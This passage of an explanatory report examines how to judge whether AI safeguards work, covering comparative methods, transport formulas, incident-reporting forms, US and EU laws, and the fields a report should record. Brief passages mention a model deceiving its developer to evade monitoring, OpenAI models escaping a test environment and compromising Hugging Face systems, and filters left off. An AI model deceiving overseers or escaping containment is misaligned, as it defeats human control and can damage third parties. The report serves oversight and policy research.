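Even a neat answer would describe only the five sites. Rubinson and Ragin say that QCA can identify the combinations that go with an outcome but "cannot tell you why". To find out why, researchers have to return to evidence from inside the cases, such as the hospital's logs.

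### How easily a pattern appears by chance

A truth table of five sites is as vulnerable to chance matches as a meta-regression. Suppose each report also answers ten yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with approval, such as whether the building has a canteen, and that every answer is as random as a coin toss. One question can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of answers across five sites. Two of these separate the successes from the failures: yes at the three successes and no at the two failures, or the reverse. Each question therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of fitting perfectly, and

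chance that at least one of the ten fits = 1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48%

(The earlier figure of 75% was for twenty characteristics, each of which had to divide the sites into two groups.)

The chance rises to about 60% if the analyst also accepts two answers joined by "and", such as "has a canteen and no car park". A truth table with all ten questions has 1,024 rows, and the chance that a successful site shares a row with a failed one is below 1%. The table will then almost always fit perfectly, because it just lists the individual sites.

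The sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticised QCA for this weakness and suggested shuffling the data to see whether the method still finds a pattern. Three successes can be distributed among five sites in ten ways, and only one matches the column for time. So even an analyst who had chosen time in advance would have had a 1 in 10 chance of seeing this perfect fit by luck.

*The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Gibson and Vann, 2016) turned Lieberson's idea into a simulation with 2.5 million runs on random data, using 10 to 60 cases and up to six conditions. The most effective of the usual precautions was to ignore rows with few cases. Raising the minimum number of cases per row by one cut the odds of a spurious result by 51% on average. Adding cases without raising the minimum made spurious results slightly more likely. These precautions are little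 use with five sites. Requiring two sites per row would remove both rows with failures and leave us nothing to compare with the successes.

Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, notes that a single QCA involves many hypothesis tests, and that many researchers don't understand how this affects the rate of false positives. The same problem arises in a realist synthesis if researchers read five reports looking for whatever the successes have in common. They may not notice how many features they considered and rejected, because they never wrote them down.

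The analyst can fix this by stating the theory first and then testing it on new sites. The theory might be that approval will at least halve errors where reviewers have time and authority, but not where they lack time. If success at each new site were a coin toss, the theory would be right about one site half the time, but about five in a row only 3% of the time. The analyst should also look for a site where reviewers have time but no authority, because only such a site can fill the empty row.

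### Two reanalyses of real trials

QCA reanalyses of trials from earlier reviews show how difficult this remedy is in practice. Thomas, O'Mara-Eves and Brunton (2014), in *Using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in systematic reviews of complex interventions*, examined 12 trials of community programmes that encouraged mothers to breastfeed. They began with three conditions: whether the community had defined the health need, whether its members helped design the programme, and whether lay people delivered it. These conditions didn't distinguish the highly effective programmes from the others. Only one of the eight possible combinations met the researchers' standard for consistency, and only one trial had that combination.

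Thomas and colleagues went back to the trials and developed two new conditions, the intensity of support around the birth and the quality of the programme. Three of the four combinations now met the standard, and they covered six trials. The new explanation is plausible, since mothers most need help in the days around a birth. But Thomas and colleagues tested the conditions on the same 12 trials they had drawn them from, so the good fit is weak evidence. They describe openly what they changed, so readers can see this.

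Sutcliffe, Kneale and Thomas (2022), in *'Leading from the front' implementation increases the success of influenza vaccination drives*, also tested their explanation on a second set of studies. They started from a meta-analysis of efforts to get health workers vaccinated against flu. Strict mandates, such as dismissal for refusing, cut the risk of staying unvaccinated by 82% on average, but the results varied a lot. Education programmes had no clear effect.

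Sutcliffe and colleagues compared 11 strict mandates on four conditions. The more successful hospitals had support from their leaders, had tried other measures in earlier years, and had either educated staff or given them a chance to raise concerns. Education was therefore part of a successful combination, even though it had no clear effect as a programme of its own. These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Similarly, a benefits office might gain nothing from giving its reviewers more time if they still couldn't refuse a decision.

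The 11 mandates covered only five of the 16 possible combinations, so a second test was valuable. Sutcliffe and colleagues took the ten most effective and ten least effective of 57 other programmes and found a similar pattern, but the reports on two successful programmes didn't mention support from leaders. The researchers had coded anything unmentioned as absent, and they reasoned that these two reports, both short letters to journals, had no room for such details. The pattern held once they added "letter" as a further condition. They may well be right about the letters, but they had to add a condition to fit the second set of studies, so the second test doesn't fully confirm their theory.

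The four conditions also came from the trial researchers' own explanations of why their campaigns had succeeded. Researchers whose campaign failed have less reason to praise their leaders, so their report may not mention leadership even if the leaders were just as supportive. The same could happen with the approval steps if managers described their reviewers' authority only after seeing the error counts.

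### Calculating the effect at the insurer

Suppose the theory about time passes its test. The insurer no longer has to rely on a single precedent, because it can combine error rates from elsewhere with its own mix of hurried and unhurried claims. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a calculation is valid, a property they call transportability. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in each age group. People in New York are older on average. To predict the result there, the researchers keep the results for each age group and reweight them by New York's age distribution:

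P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the sum covers all age groups. do(x) means someone imposes the treatment x, as in a trial, instead of observing who happens to receive it. The star marks the new place. For the insurer, y is a wrong payment, x is the approval step, and z is whether the reviewer has enough time for the claim.

Suppose approval cuts errors from 10% to 2% where reviewers have time, and from 10% to 9% where they don't. These are the risk ratios of the hospital and the refunds desk. The insurer's staff have enough time for 20% of claims:

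expected errors = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.6%

If the insurer hired enough people to give 80% of claims proper attention, the figure would be:

expected errors = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.4%

Approval would therefore prevent about a quarter of the errors with the current staff and two thirds with the larger team. The pooled average is 4.9% in both cases.

This precision depends on the 2% and 9% being real effects of approval, drawn from fair comparisons, and on both holding at the insurer. For them to hold there, the baseline errors must be similar and about as easy to spot, and the reviewers must have the same authority. If the insurer's staff couldn't refuse a claim, the 2% would no longer apply, and none of the five sites could provide a figure to replace it. As a rough guide, Coast's pharmacists let through 84% of wrong doses, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 8.4%. With 8.4% in place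 of the 2%, and 9% (or a little more) for hurried claims, the larger team would leave about 9% of claims wrong instead of 3.4%.

The insurer also has to measure time itself, not a stand-in for it. In one version of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, two people with equal skills in the two cities may differ in age, and so respond differently to the treatment. Cases per hour could mislead the insurer in the same way. Ten an hour gave the pharmacists at North plenty of time to check a dose, but it might be far too many for someone reading a forty-page claim.

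The safeguard may also change the condition. Suppose staff now have enough time for 80% of claims, but the new approval step adds so much work that the share falls to 50%. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula here uses the distribution of z after the treatment begins. If the two error rates still hold, the insurer should expect 5.5% wrong payments, not 3.4%. A survey of workloads conducted before the change would therefore make approval look better than it will be.

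Pearl and Bareinboim's method makes such assumptions visible. Researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark each process that might work differently in the new place. Leaving a process unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both places. A researcher who marks every process can't apply any result from one place to the other without further evidence. The insurer needs knowledge of its own claims department to decide which processes to mark.

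### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), distinguishes the claim "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from "it will work for us". A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided food, health care and advice for mothers, and malnutrition there fell. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with at least half of the fall. Bangladesh copied the project. After six years, according to Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere, even though carers in those areas knew more about feeding children. Something must have prevented that knowledge from improving the children's nutrition.

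Cartwright argues that a policy can rarely produce its effect without support factors, which are the other conditions it needs to work. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) gives the example of smaller school classes. They worked in Tennessee, but California's experience showed that they need enough good teachers and rooms. Time and authority are support factors for an approval step. A policy's average effect depends on how often all its support factors occur together, so it will usually differ between groups of sites even if the underlying causes work in the same way.

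Comparing sites can't reveal the effect of a support factor they all share. Suppose reviewers at all five sites could see the original documents, but the insurer's staff will see only the AI system's summary. That difference could make approval nearly useless, but no truth table or meta-regression of the five sites would show that access to the documents matters, because it never varied. The transport formula would leave it out too. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) therefore requires evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, and that a complete set of support factors is present there for at least some people.

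The insurer can look for such factors by following a claim through the process. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, advise planners to write down each step by which a policy should lead to its result, then ask what the step needs and what could block or weaken it. They apply this to a child protection service where managers stopped auditing files alone and began discussing cases with the practitioners. In one step, the managers' praise and criticism should change how practitioners work, but a lack of time could weaken this effect. For the insurer, the reviewer must receive the right documents, read them, recognise the error and refuse the claim. The refusal must also arrive before the money goes out, so refusing a claim in the morning would be too late if payments went out automatically at midnight.

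A sceptic can always suggest another support factor, so the list has no obvious end. The insurer can limit this problem by testing the whole chain. It could put 50 claims with known errors into the queue and see how many the staff stop, and at which step the others get through. This costs little, as long as someone cancels any payments on the claims that get through.

### An order for combining the methods

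The three methods are most useful in an order that lets each supply what the next one needs:

1. Write down the theory and the conditions to record, such as time and authority. Have someone code these from the reports without seeing the results.
2. Pool the results that estimate the same effect, and report how much it varies as well as the average. If it hardly varies across many sites like the new one, this may be enough.
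3. If the effect does vary, use all the reports to explain why, including those with no usable numbers. Lay out the sites in a truth table to see which combinations are missing.
4. Test the explanation on new sites, or on reports set aside at the start.
5. Compare the new deployment with past cases on the features that passed the test. If error rates for each condition are available, calculate the expected effect.
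6. Check the support factors on the spot, and record a prediction before the safeguard starts.

Case-based reasoning comes late because it depends on knowing which similarities between cases matter. Someone short of time may have to start with it anyway, and should then treat the choice of precedent as a guess.

Parts of this order have precedents in research. *Clarifying differences between review designs and methods* describes reviews in which researchers synthesise different kinds of study separately, then combine and contrast the results in a third synthesis. In *Using qualitative comparative analysis in a systematic review of a complex intervention*, Kahwati, Jacobs and colleagues (2016) added QCA to a completed review of programmes that help patients take their medicines.

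A serious objection to mixing methods is that it can hide disagreement. The conclusion "approval works in the right conditions" seems to fit all three methods, but it leaves out the difference between 3% and 9% wrong payments at the insurer. The methods also give researchers many ways to remove a conflict. Thomas and colleagues list eight ways to deal with contradictory rows in a truth table, including replacing the conditions, reclassifying the studies and letting the majority decide. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of shared care*, a plan for a realist review, has researchers "situate" conflicting results by explaining how different contexts led to them. Each of these can be reasonable, but a researcher who is free to choose among them after seeing the results can nearly always reach agreement.

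Agreement between the methods may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a meta-regression, a truth table and a realist synthesis all point to reviewers' time, they are still using reports from the same five sites, so an error in one report would affect all three.

The analyst can show any disagreement between the methods by publishing each one's prediction separately before the safeguard starts. Suppose the insurer uses approval on 1,000 claims, and auditors later examine all of them.

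| Basis for the prediction (invented) | Expected wrong payments in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| The bank as precedent | 30 |
| Pooled average | 49 |
| Transport formula, with time for 20% of claims | 76 |
| The refunds desk as precedent | 90 |

If the transport formula is right, the count should fall between about 60 and 92 in 95% of such trials. A result of 76 would therefore be strong evidence against the bank as a precedent and against the pooled average, but it wouldn't rule out the refunds desk. The theory behind the formula also predicts that about 72 of the 76 errors should be in claims that the staff had no time to check. The insurer can test this by comparing the auditors' list with its record of how long each reviewer spent.

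## What do current reporting forms and laws collect?

Outsiders will learn how long the insurer's staff spend on each claim only if the insurer reports it. What organisations report depends largely on reporting forms and laws. Most AI incident forms have space to describe the harm and the company's response, but little or none for the safeguards that were already in place.

### Four forms compared

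Other bodies have drawn on a form from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

They started with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including two collections of AI incidents and a product recall portal. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 that covered other relevant details. People who run recall portals or collect news reports have little reason to count the times a product worked, so this method was unlikely to produce a question about exposure.

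In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, turned the OECD's criteria into a machine-readable data format. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has eight required fields, the OECD's seven plus a version number. Its severity scale omits the OECD's top level, "disaster", and lists "incident" twice.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. The Commission published a separate template for the most powerful general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing forms differ in what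 they collect, and in July 2026 they proposed their own template.

| What a report could record | OECD | ETSI | European Commission, high-risk systems | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place before the incident | No field | No field | No field | One field, apparently optional |
| Cause | How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory) | The same (required) | What went wrong and the likely cause; root causes in the final report | Suspected contributing factors (apparently mandatory) |
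| Conditions of use | Industry, business function, level of autonomy (all optional) | The same (all optional) | Intended purpose; whether the operator was a professional | Intended use (apparently mandatory); actual use and configuration (apparently optional) |
| Action after the incident | Optional | Optional | Yes | No separate field |
| Number of people affected | Optional | No separate field | Estimated number of users | Users and non-users (apparently optional) |
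| Number of uses | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Periods without incidents | No field | No field | No field | No field |

(Sidhu and colleagues don't explain the asterisks on their template, but an asterisk usually marks a mandatory field, and the field for safeguards has none.)

That field combines "known limitations, safeguards, or mitigations relevant to the incident". The invented hospital could write "pharmacist approval" without saying whether the pharmacist opened the patient's record. A reporter might also leave out a filter that never triggered, thinking it played no part, although the fact that it didn't trigger could be the most useful thing to report about it. The template's list of contributing factors includes problems with the data, the model, user behaviour and governance, but has no option for a safeguard that failed.

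*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes components for mandatory reports rather than a finished form. Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents, which could bring in some cases where a safeguard worked. They include frequency among their measures of harm, but this isn't a rate unless the report also gives the exposure. Sidhu and colleagues also cite them in support of keeping records of existing safeguards and policies.

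Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may want more details, including causes and mitigations, from people with privileged access. They designed their form for anyone to use, and a journalist or patient wouldn't know how many orders a pharmacist signs in an hour. That is a fair reason to make a field for this number optional, but not to omit it, since the hospital could fill it in.

### Three hospitals, one set of answers

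Suppose North, City and Coast, the invented hospitals with very different approval steps, each use the OECD's form to report a wrong dose that harmed a patient. All three would enter the same industry, and would probably choose "human-in-the-loop" as the level of autonomy, because a pharmacist signs every order. Readers couldn't tell from these answers that City's pharmacists have 18 seconds per order, or that Coast's pharmacists can't hold an order.

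A careful reporter could mention these facts in the free-text description. But if the reporter leaves out workload, a researcher has to treat it as unknown.

The list of possible causes doesn't separate the hospitals well either. City might choose overreliance, but the option on the OECD and ETSI lists is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which puts a pharmacist who signs too quickly in the same category as an attacker who tricks a chatbot.

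Reports of serious harm would leave out the 52 wrong doses that pharmacists stopped, out of 150 across the three hospitals. If the 98 that got through all caused serious harm and the hospitals reported every one, a regulator would receive 10 reports from North, 46 from City and 42 from Coast. The regulator couldn't tell from these numbers whether North had the best check or just the fewest patients.

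The closest field to exposure on the OECD and ETSI forms is an optional one for the breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several countries. One of its categories, "broad deployment (e.g. sector/country)", would cover a system used throughout Malta or one used throughout India, which has more than 2,000 times as many people. That range far exceeds the factor of 100 beyond which Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate.

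Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reports could help show whether models without certain safeguards are "disproportionately implicated in harm". Their template alone isn't enough to establish this, because the comparison also depends on how common such models are. If 30 of 40 reports involve chatbots without a filter, those chatbots are overrepresented when a tenth of all chatbots lack one, but underrepresented when nine tenths do.

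The forms are more useful for linking failures to a shared model and for finding root causes. The Commission's form has fields for the software version, and Sidhu and colleagues' form has fields for the model version, so an analyst can check whether several failures involve the same model. The Commission's form also separates initial, follow-up and final reports, which gives investigators time to find a root cause. If the provider concludes in the final report that an incident wasn't reportable, it has to explain why. Some of those explanations may describe a safeguard that worked, but researchers would find them only by accident.

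### What the law requires in December 2026

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
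| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |

The two American laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones. They don't cover a hospital that adds an approval step or a bank that filters its assistant's replies. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, which New York has adopted:

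- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

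Only the last type of incident, deception by the model, can occur before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The definition might also exclude some of the best evidence that a safeguard works. If a monitor catches the deception at once, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report because the catastrophic risk never materially increased.

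New York's 72-hour deadline applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Because they take place whether or not anything has gone wrong, auditors could in principle examine a safeguard's record over a year without incidents. But like other audits, these will mostly check whether the company followed its own rules.

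The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not include near misses. Article 73 gives providers 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other cases.

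Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date set by the Act's *Article 113*, because it isn't on that article's list of exceptions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the sections that define and regulate those systems are on the list. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

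The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Until the definition applies, providers have almost nothing to report under Article 73. Consistent with this, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties when legislators provisionally agreed to the delay. If the invented hospital's prescribing system counts as a medical device, its provider may have no duty under this article until August 2028.

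The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, and an incident in July 2026 tested them. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In California, an escape like this would count as a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury.

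Regulators can also ask questions that aren't on a form. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, but these questions, too, were about safety incidents that had already happened.

All four reporting duties begin with harm or serious danger, so they produce no report when a safeguard prevents the harm. This follows from their purpose. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. A list of failures is enough for a regulator to do all of these, but not to find out whether approval steps work.

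The reports will also be scattered across agencies. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, and those under Article 73 go to national authorities in the EU. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under a separate EU law, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the AI Act adds a report only if fundamental rights are involved. A bank would have to file that extra report if its AI system unlawfully discriminated between borrowers, but might not if the system sent money to the wrong accounts. Anyone comparing approval steps in banks would need the reports filed under both laws.

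ETSI hopes to make such records easier to exchange. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a decentralised system in which each organisation keeps its own records and publishes their location. This would help researchers collect reports from many sources, though any facts that nobody recorded would still be missing.

### Why organisations hold reports back

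An incident report may be used as evidence against the company that files it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) reminds companies in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that they may face civil claims from affected users.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Its draft form for high-risk systems ends by stating that submitting it doesn't amount to a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This should stop people from treating the form as a confession, but a claimant could probably still use the facts in it if a court let them see it.

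The facts that explain why a safeguard failed are often the most damaging to the organization reporting them. A patient's lawyer could use the fact that City gave its pharmacists 18 seconds per order, so City, unlike North, would have a good reason to leave an optional workload field blank.

Blank fields can therefore mislead researchers even when every organisation reports every incident. In an invented example, 20 hospitals each report that an approval step failed, and reviewers were short of time at 15 of them. Twelve of those 15 leave the workload field blank, while the five hospitals with no shortage of time all fill it in. A researcher using the eight completed fields would conclude that reviewers were short of time in 38% of the failures (three of eight), when the true figure is 75% (15 of 20).

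Fines do give companies a reason to report, but perhaps not a strong one. Under the RAISE Act, the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A company that expects a large lawsuit might decide that not reporting is cheaper, although it would risk its reputation if someone else revealed the incident.

A duty to report can discourage a company from looking for harm. The Commission's draft form has a field for the date the company became aware that an incident was reportable. A company that reads few of its chatbot's conversations will therefore have fewer forms to fill in than a more careful competitor.

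Companies do pay for some kinds of report. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that eight explicitly mention bug bounties, which are rewards for people who find weaknesses. The frameworks may not describe everything the companies do. Bounties encourage outsiders to find ways around a filter, so they too mostly produce evidence of failure.

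### What other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries to see what the United States might adopt for AI. It describes a reporting system by seven features: its policy goal, who sends and receives the reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, how reporting is enforced, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report.

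What people are willing to report depends partly on who receives the report. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pharmacist who nearly missed an overdose might tell such an agency more than they would tell the authority that licenses the hospital.

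Anonymity makes reporting safer, but it also makes it harder to check a report or ask follow-up questions. The current AI forms tend to ask who the reporter is. ETSI's required submitter field covers a name, a physical address and a working email address, and Sidhu and colleagues' template appears to require a first name and surname. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, have anonymous channels for their own staff. A possible compromise is a confidential system in which the recipient knows who sent the report but removes the name before sharing it.

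Wei and Heim also consider using mandatory thresholds together with voluntary channels. The two can collect different evidence. A mandatory duty makes it harder for a company to hide a death, while a voluntary channel could collect a report of an overdose that a pharmacist caught, which no current duty covers. Volunteers won't be typical, so their reports can show how a safeguard works but not how often it works.

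None of the four forms has a field for whether the remedy worked, although the Commission's draft form includes a question on whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment. A second report of the same failure in a repaired system would show that the repair wasn't enough. If no second report arrives, the repair may have worked, the company may have withdrawn the system, or nobody may have noticed the next failure.

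### The case against wider duties

Dixon and Frase want mandatory reporting to include near misses and all incidents, however minor. One reason to do so is that some harms look trivial one at a time but are severe in total, a point Sidhu and colleagues take from earlier work on the AI Incident Database. For example, a benefits chatbot could give slightly wrong advice to 100,000 people without causing a single serious incident.

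Reporting every near miss could create a lot of work for organisations and for the authorities that have to read the reports. A large chatbot provider's filter might block thousands of replies a day, and a form for each would make the few that matter hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues see a similar problem inside companies, where staff already get so many alerts that it is hard to check each one. This is a good argument against requiring a full report on every near miss, but a weaker one against requiring a monthly total, which the provider's software could probably produce automatically.

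Privacy is harder to deal with because investigators learn most from detailed records, and many of those contain what users typed. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes or combined people's data. In a small hospital, a date, a ward and an unusual drug might be enough to identify a patient. Collecting less data reduces the risk but leaves investigators with gaps, and Sidhu and colleagues accept that their principles of privacy and traceability conflict here.

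A detailed report can also help attackers. The OECD and ETSI forms have an optional field for the steps needed to reproduce an incident. Engineers need these steps to repair a filter, but if a user obtained instructions for explosives, the steps would also show others how to obtain them. Authorities can keep such details secret, at least until the provider has fixed the weakness, but while they do, outside researchers can't check the official account of why the filter failed.

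These objections apply mainly to detailed accounts of individual events. The numbers of orders that City's pharmacists signed and stopped last month would identify no patient and give an attacker very little help. A company might still refuse to publish such totals because they would show competitors how many people use its product.

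## What must a report record to support a claim about mechanism?

In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products answered questions that American voters commonly typed into Google before the midterm elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, and ChatGPT did so one time in ten.

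An error rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were on. Gardner's summary doesn't specify whether the testers used Claude's web version or the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own products.

The choice could affect the results. As Ezell and colleagues explain, a developer's standing instructions normally accompany every conversation in its own app, but may be missing when a programmer connects to the model directly. Suppose a tester tried Claude both ways and got similar error rates. What this showed would depend on which safeguards were on:

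| Safeguards on the developer interface | Safeguards on the web version | What similar error rates would show |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | The safeguards made little difference to these answers |
| On | On | How Claude performs with the safeguards, but not what they contribute |
| Off | Off | How Claude performs without the safeguards |

An extra field stating whether the safeguards were active for each answer would settle this. The tester and Anthropic would have to fill it in together, since the tester knows which interface produced each answer and Anthropic knows which safeguards run on that interface. Developers have disputed test results on similar grounds. Fortune (2024) quotes a Meta spokesman who called the findings of an earlier election test "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror a typical person's experience with a chatbot.

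A safeguard can also be off for a long time without outsiders knowing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. A researcher who assumed they were on and found no harm in those exchanges would have wrongly credited the filters for that result.

### Fifteen fields

A claim about mechanism contains several smaller claims. For example, the claim that an approval step works because reviewers catch errors implies that the step was in force, that reviewers noticed errors and stopped them, that fewer errors took effect as a result, and that nothing else explains the difference. A report should record what readers need to check each of these claims and to judge where else to expect the same result.

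| Field | What to write | What readers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and version | What it does, which cases it covers and when it last changed | That two reports describe the same safeguard |
| Expected mechanism | How it should prevent harm, written and dated before deployment | That nobody made up the explanation afterwards |
| Whether it was active | When and where it was on, and how someone checked | That it could have affected the result |
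| Other safeguards | Anything else that could stop the same harm | That this safeguard made the difference |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Whether several sites share one model's mistakes |
| Exposure | The number of uses or opportunities for harm | How often harm occurred |
| Comparison | What happened without the safeguard, and who or what decided which cases went without it; or "none" | That the safeguard reduced harm |
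| Activations | How many were correct, mistaken, missed and overridden | How often it did its job, and at what cost |
| Intermediate steps | What people or software did between the safeguard's start and the outcome | Which step succeeded or failed |
| Context | Users, workload, authority and attackers' effort | Where else to expect the same result |
| Outcome and detection | The harm, its definition and how people found it | That a change in reports reflects a change in harm |
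| Near misses and quiet periods | Harms stopped in time; periods without activations, and the exposure in them | Whether a silent log means safety, low use or a fault |
| Changes during the period | Dates of updates, new staff, publicity and similar events | That the result belongs to one stable arrangement |
| Rival explanations | Other possible causes, with the evidence for and against them | That anyone looked for another cause |
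| Reporter's stake | Who wrote and paid for the record, and what they could gain | How sceptically to read its judgements |

The activation counts need the most care. For a filter, a correct activation blocks a dangerous reply, and a mistaken one blocks a harmless reply. A missed case is a dangerous reply that the filter doesn't block, and an overridden case is a reply that someone releases after the filter blocks it. The safeguard's own log can't supply the number of missed cases, because the filter didn't identify them as dangerous. Someone has to look for them separately, for example by auditing a random sample of replies.

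Data about intermediate steps can look better than the outcome. In an update earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported testing two Claude models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures could be right even if a third of Claude's answers about voting logistics were wrong in October, because a model can search and still find an old page or misread a new one. The two sets of questions also differed, and Gardner's summary names the product, Claude, but not the model that answered. If the report recorded whether Claude searched before each wrong answer, engineers would know whether to work on getting Claude to search or on how it uses the results.

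Exposure can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Complaints about voting answers could therefore have risen tenfold that day without any change in Claude's accuracy. In the first analysis, from October, requests that violated the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in the sample of 250,000. That is too few to show whether a safeguard against such requests works.

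The safeguard may also have changed during the test. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and voter identification later that month. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) said the information would come from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. If the change arrived on time, an October error rate could mix answers from before and after it, which a report could separate by recording the date of each answer.

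Anthropic and the testers also each had a stake in what people concluded about chatbots and the election. After the election, Anthropic wrote of its own product, "Our safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, and misuse remained rare". The nonprofit's test came from Dewey Digital, a firm that had built new software for the nonprofit and hoped the findings would help people prepare "AI strategies". These stakes are a reason to rely more on their counts than on their conclusions, though they don't make either party wrong.

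### A completed record

In this invented record, the insurer from the previous section reports what happened when its staff began approving AI-drafted claim decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, exactly 10% of the AI system's drafts are wrong in each group. All the claims are small, and the insurer corrects wrong payments after the audit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and version | A claims handler must approve each AI-drafted decision before payment. Version 2 of the rule, in force since 2 March 2026, lets handlers refuse any draft. |
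| Expected mechanism (dated 20 February) | Handlers compare the draft with the customer's documents and refuse it if it is wrong. They should open fewer documents and catch fewer errors when they are short of time. |
| Whether it was active | Yes, from 2 March to 24 April, according to the payment log. The exception was three hours on 12 March, when a fault paid 30 claims unseen. Three were wrong and count as missed. |
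| Other safeguards | A fraud check before drafting and a $500 payment limit, in both groups |
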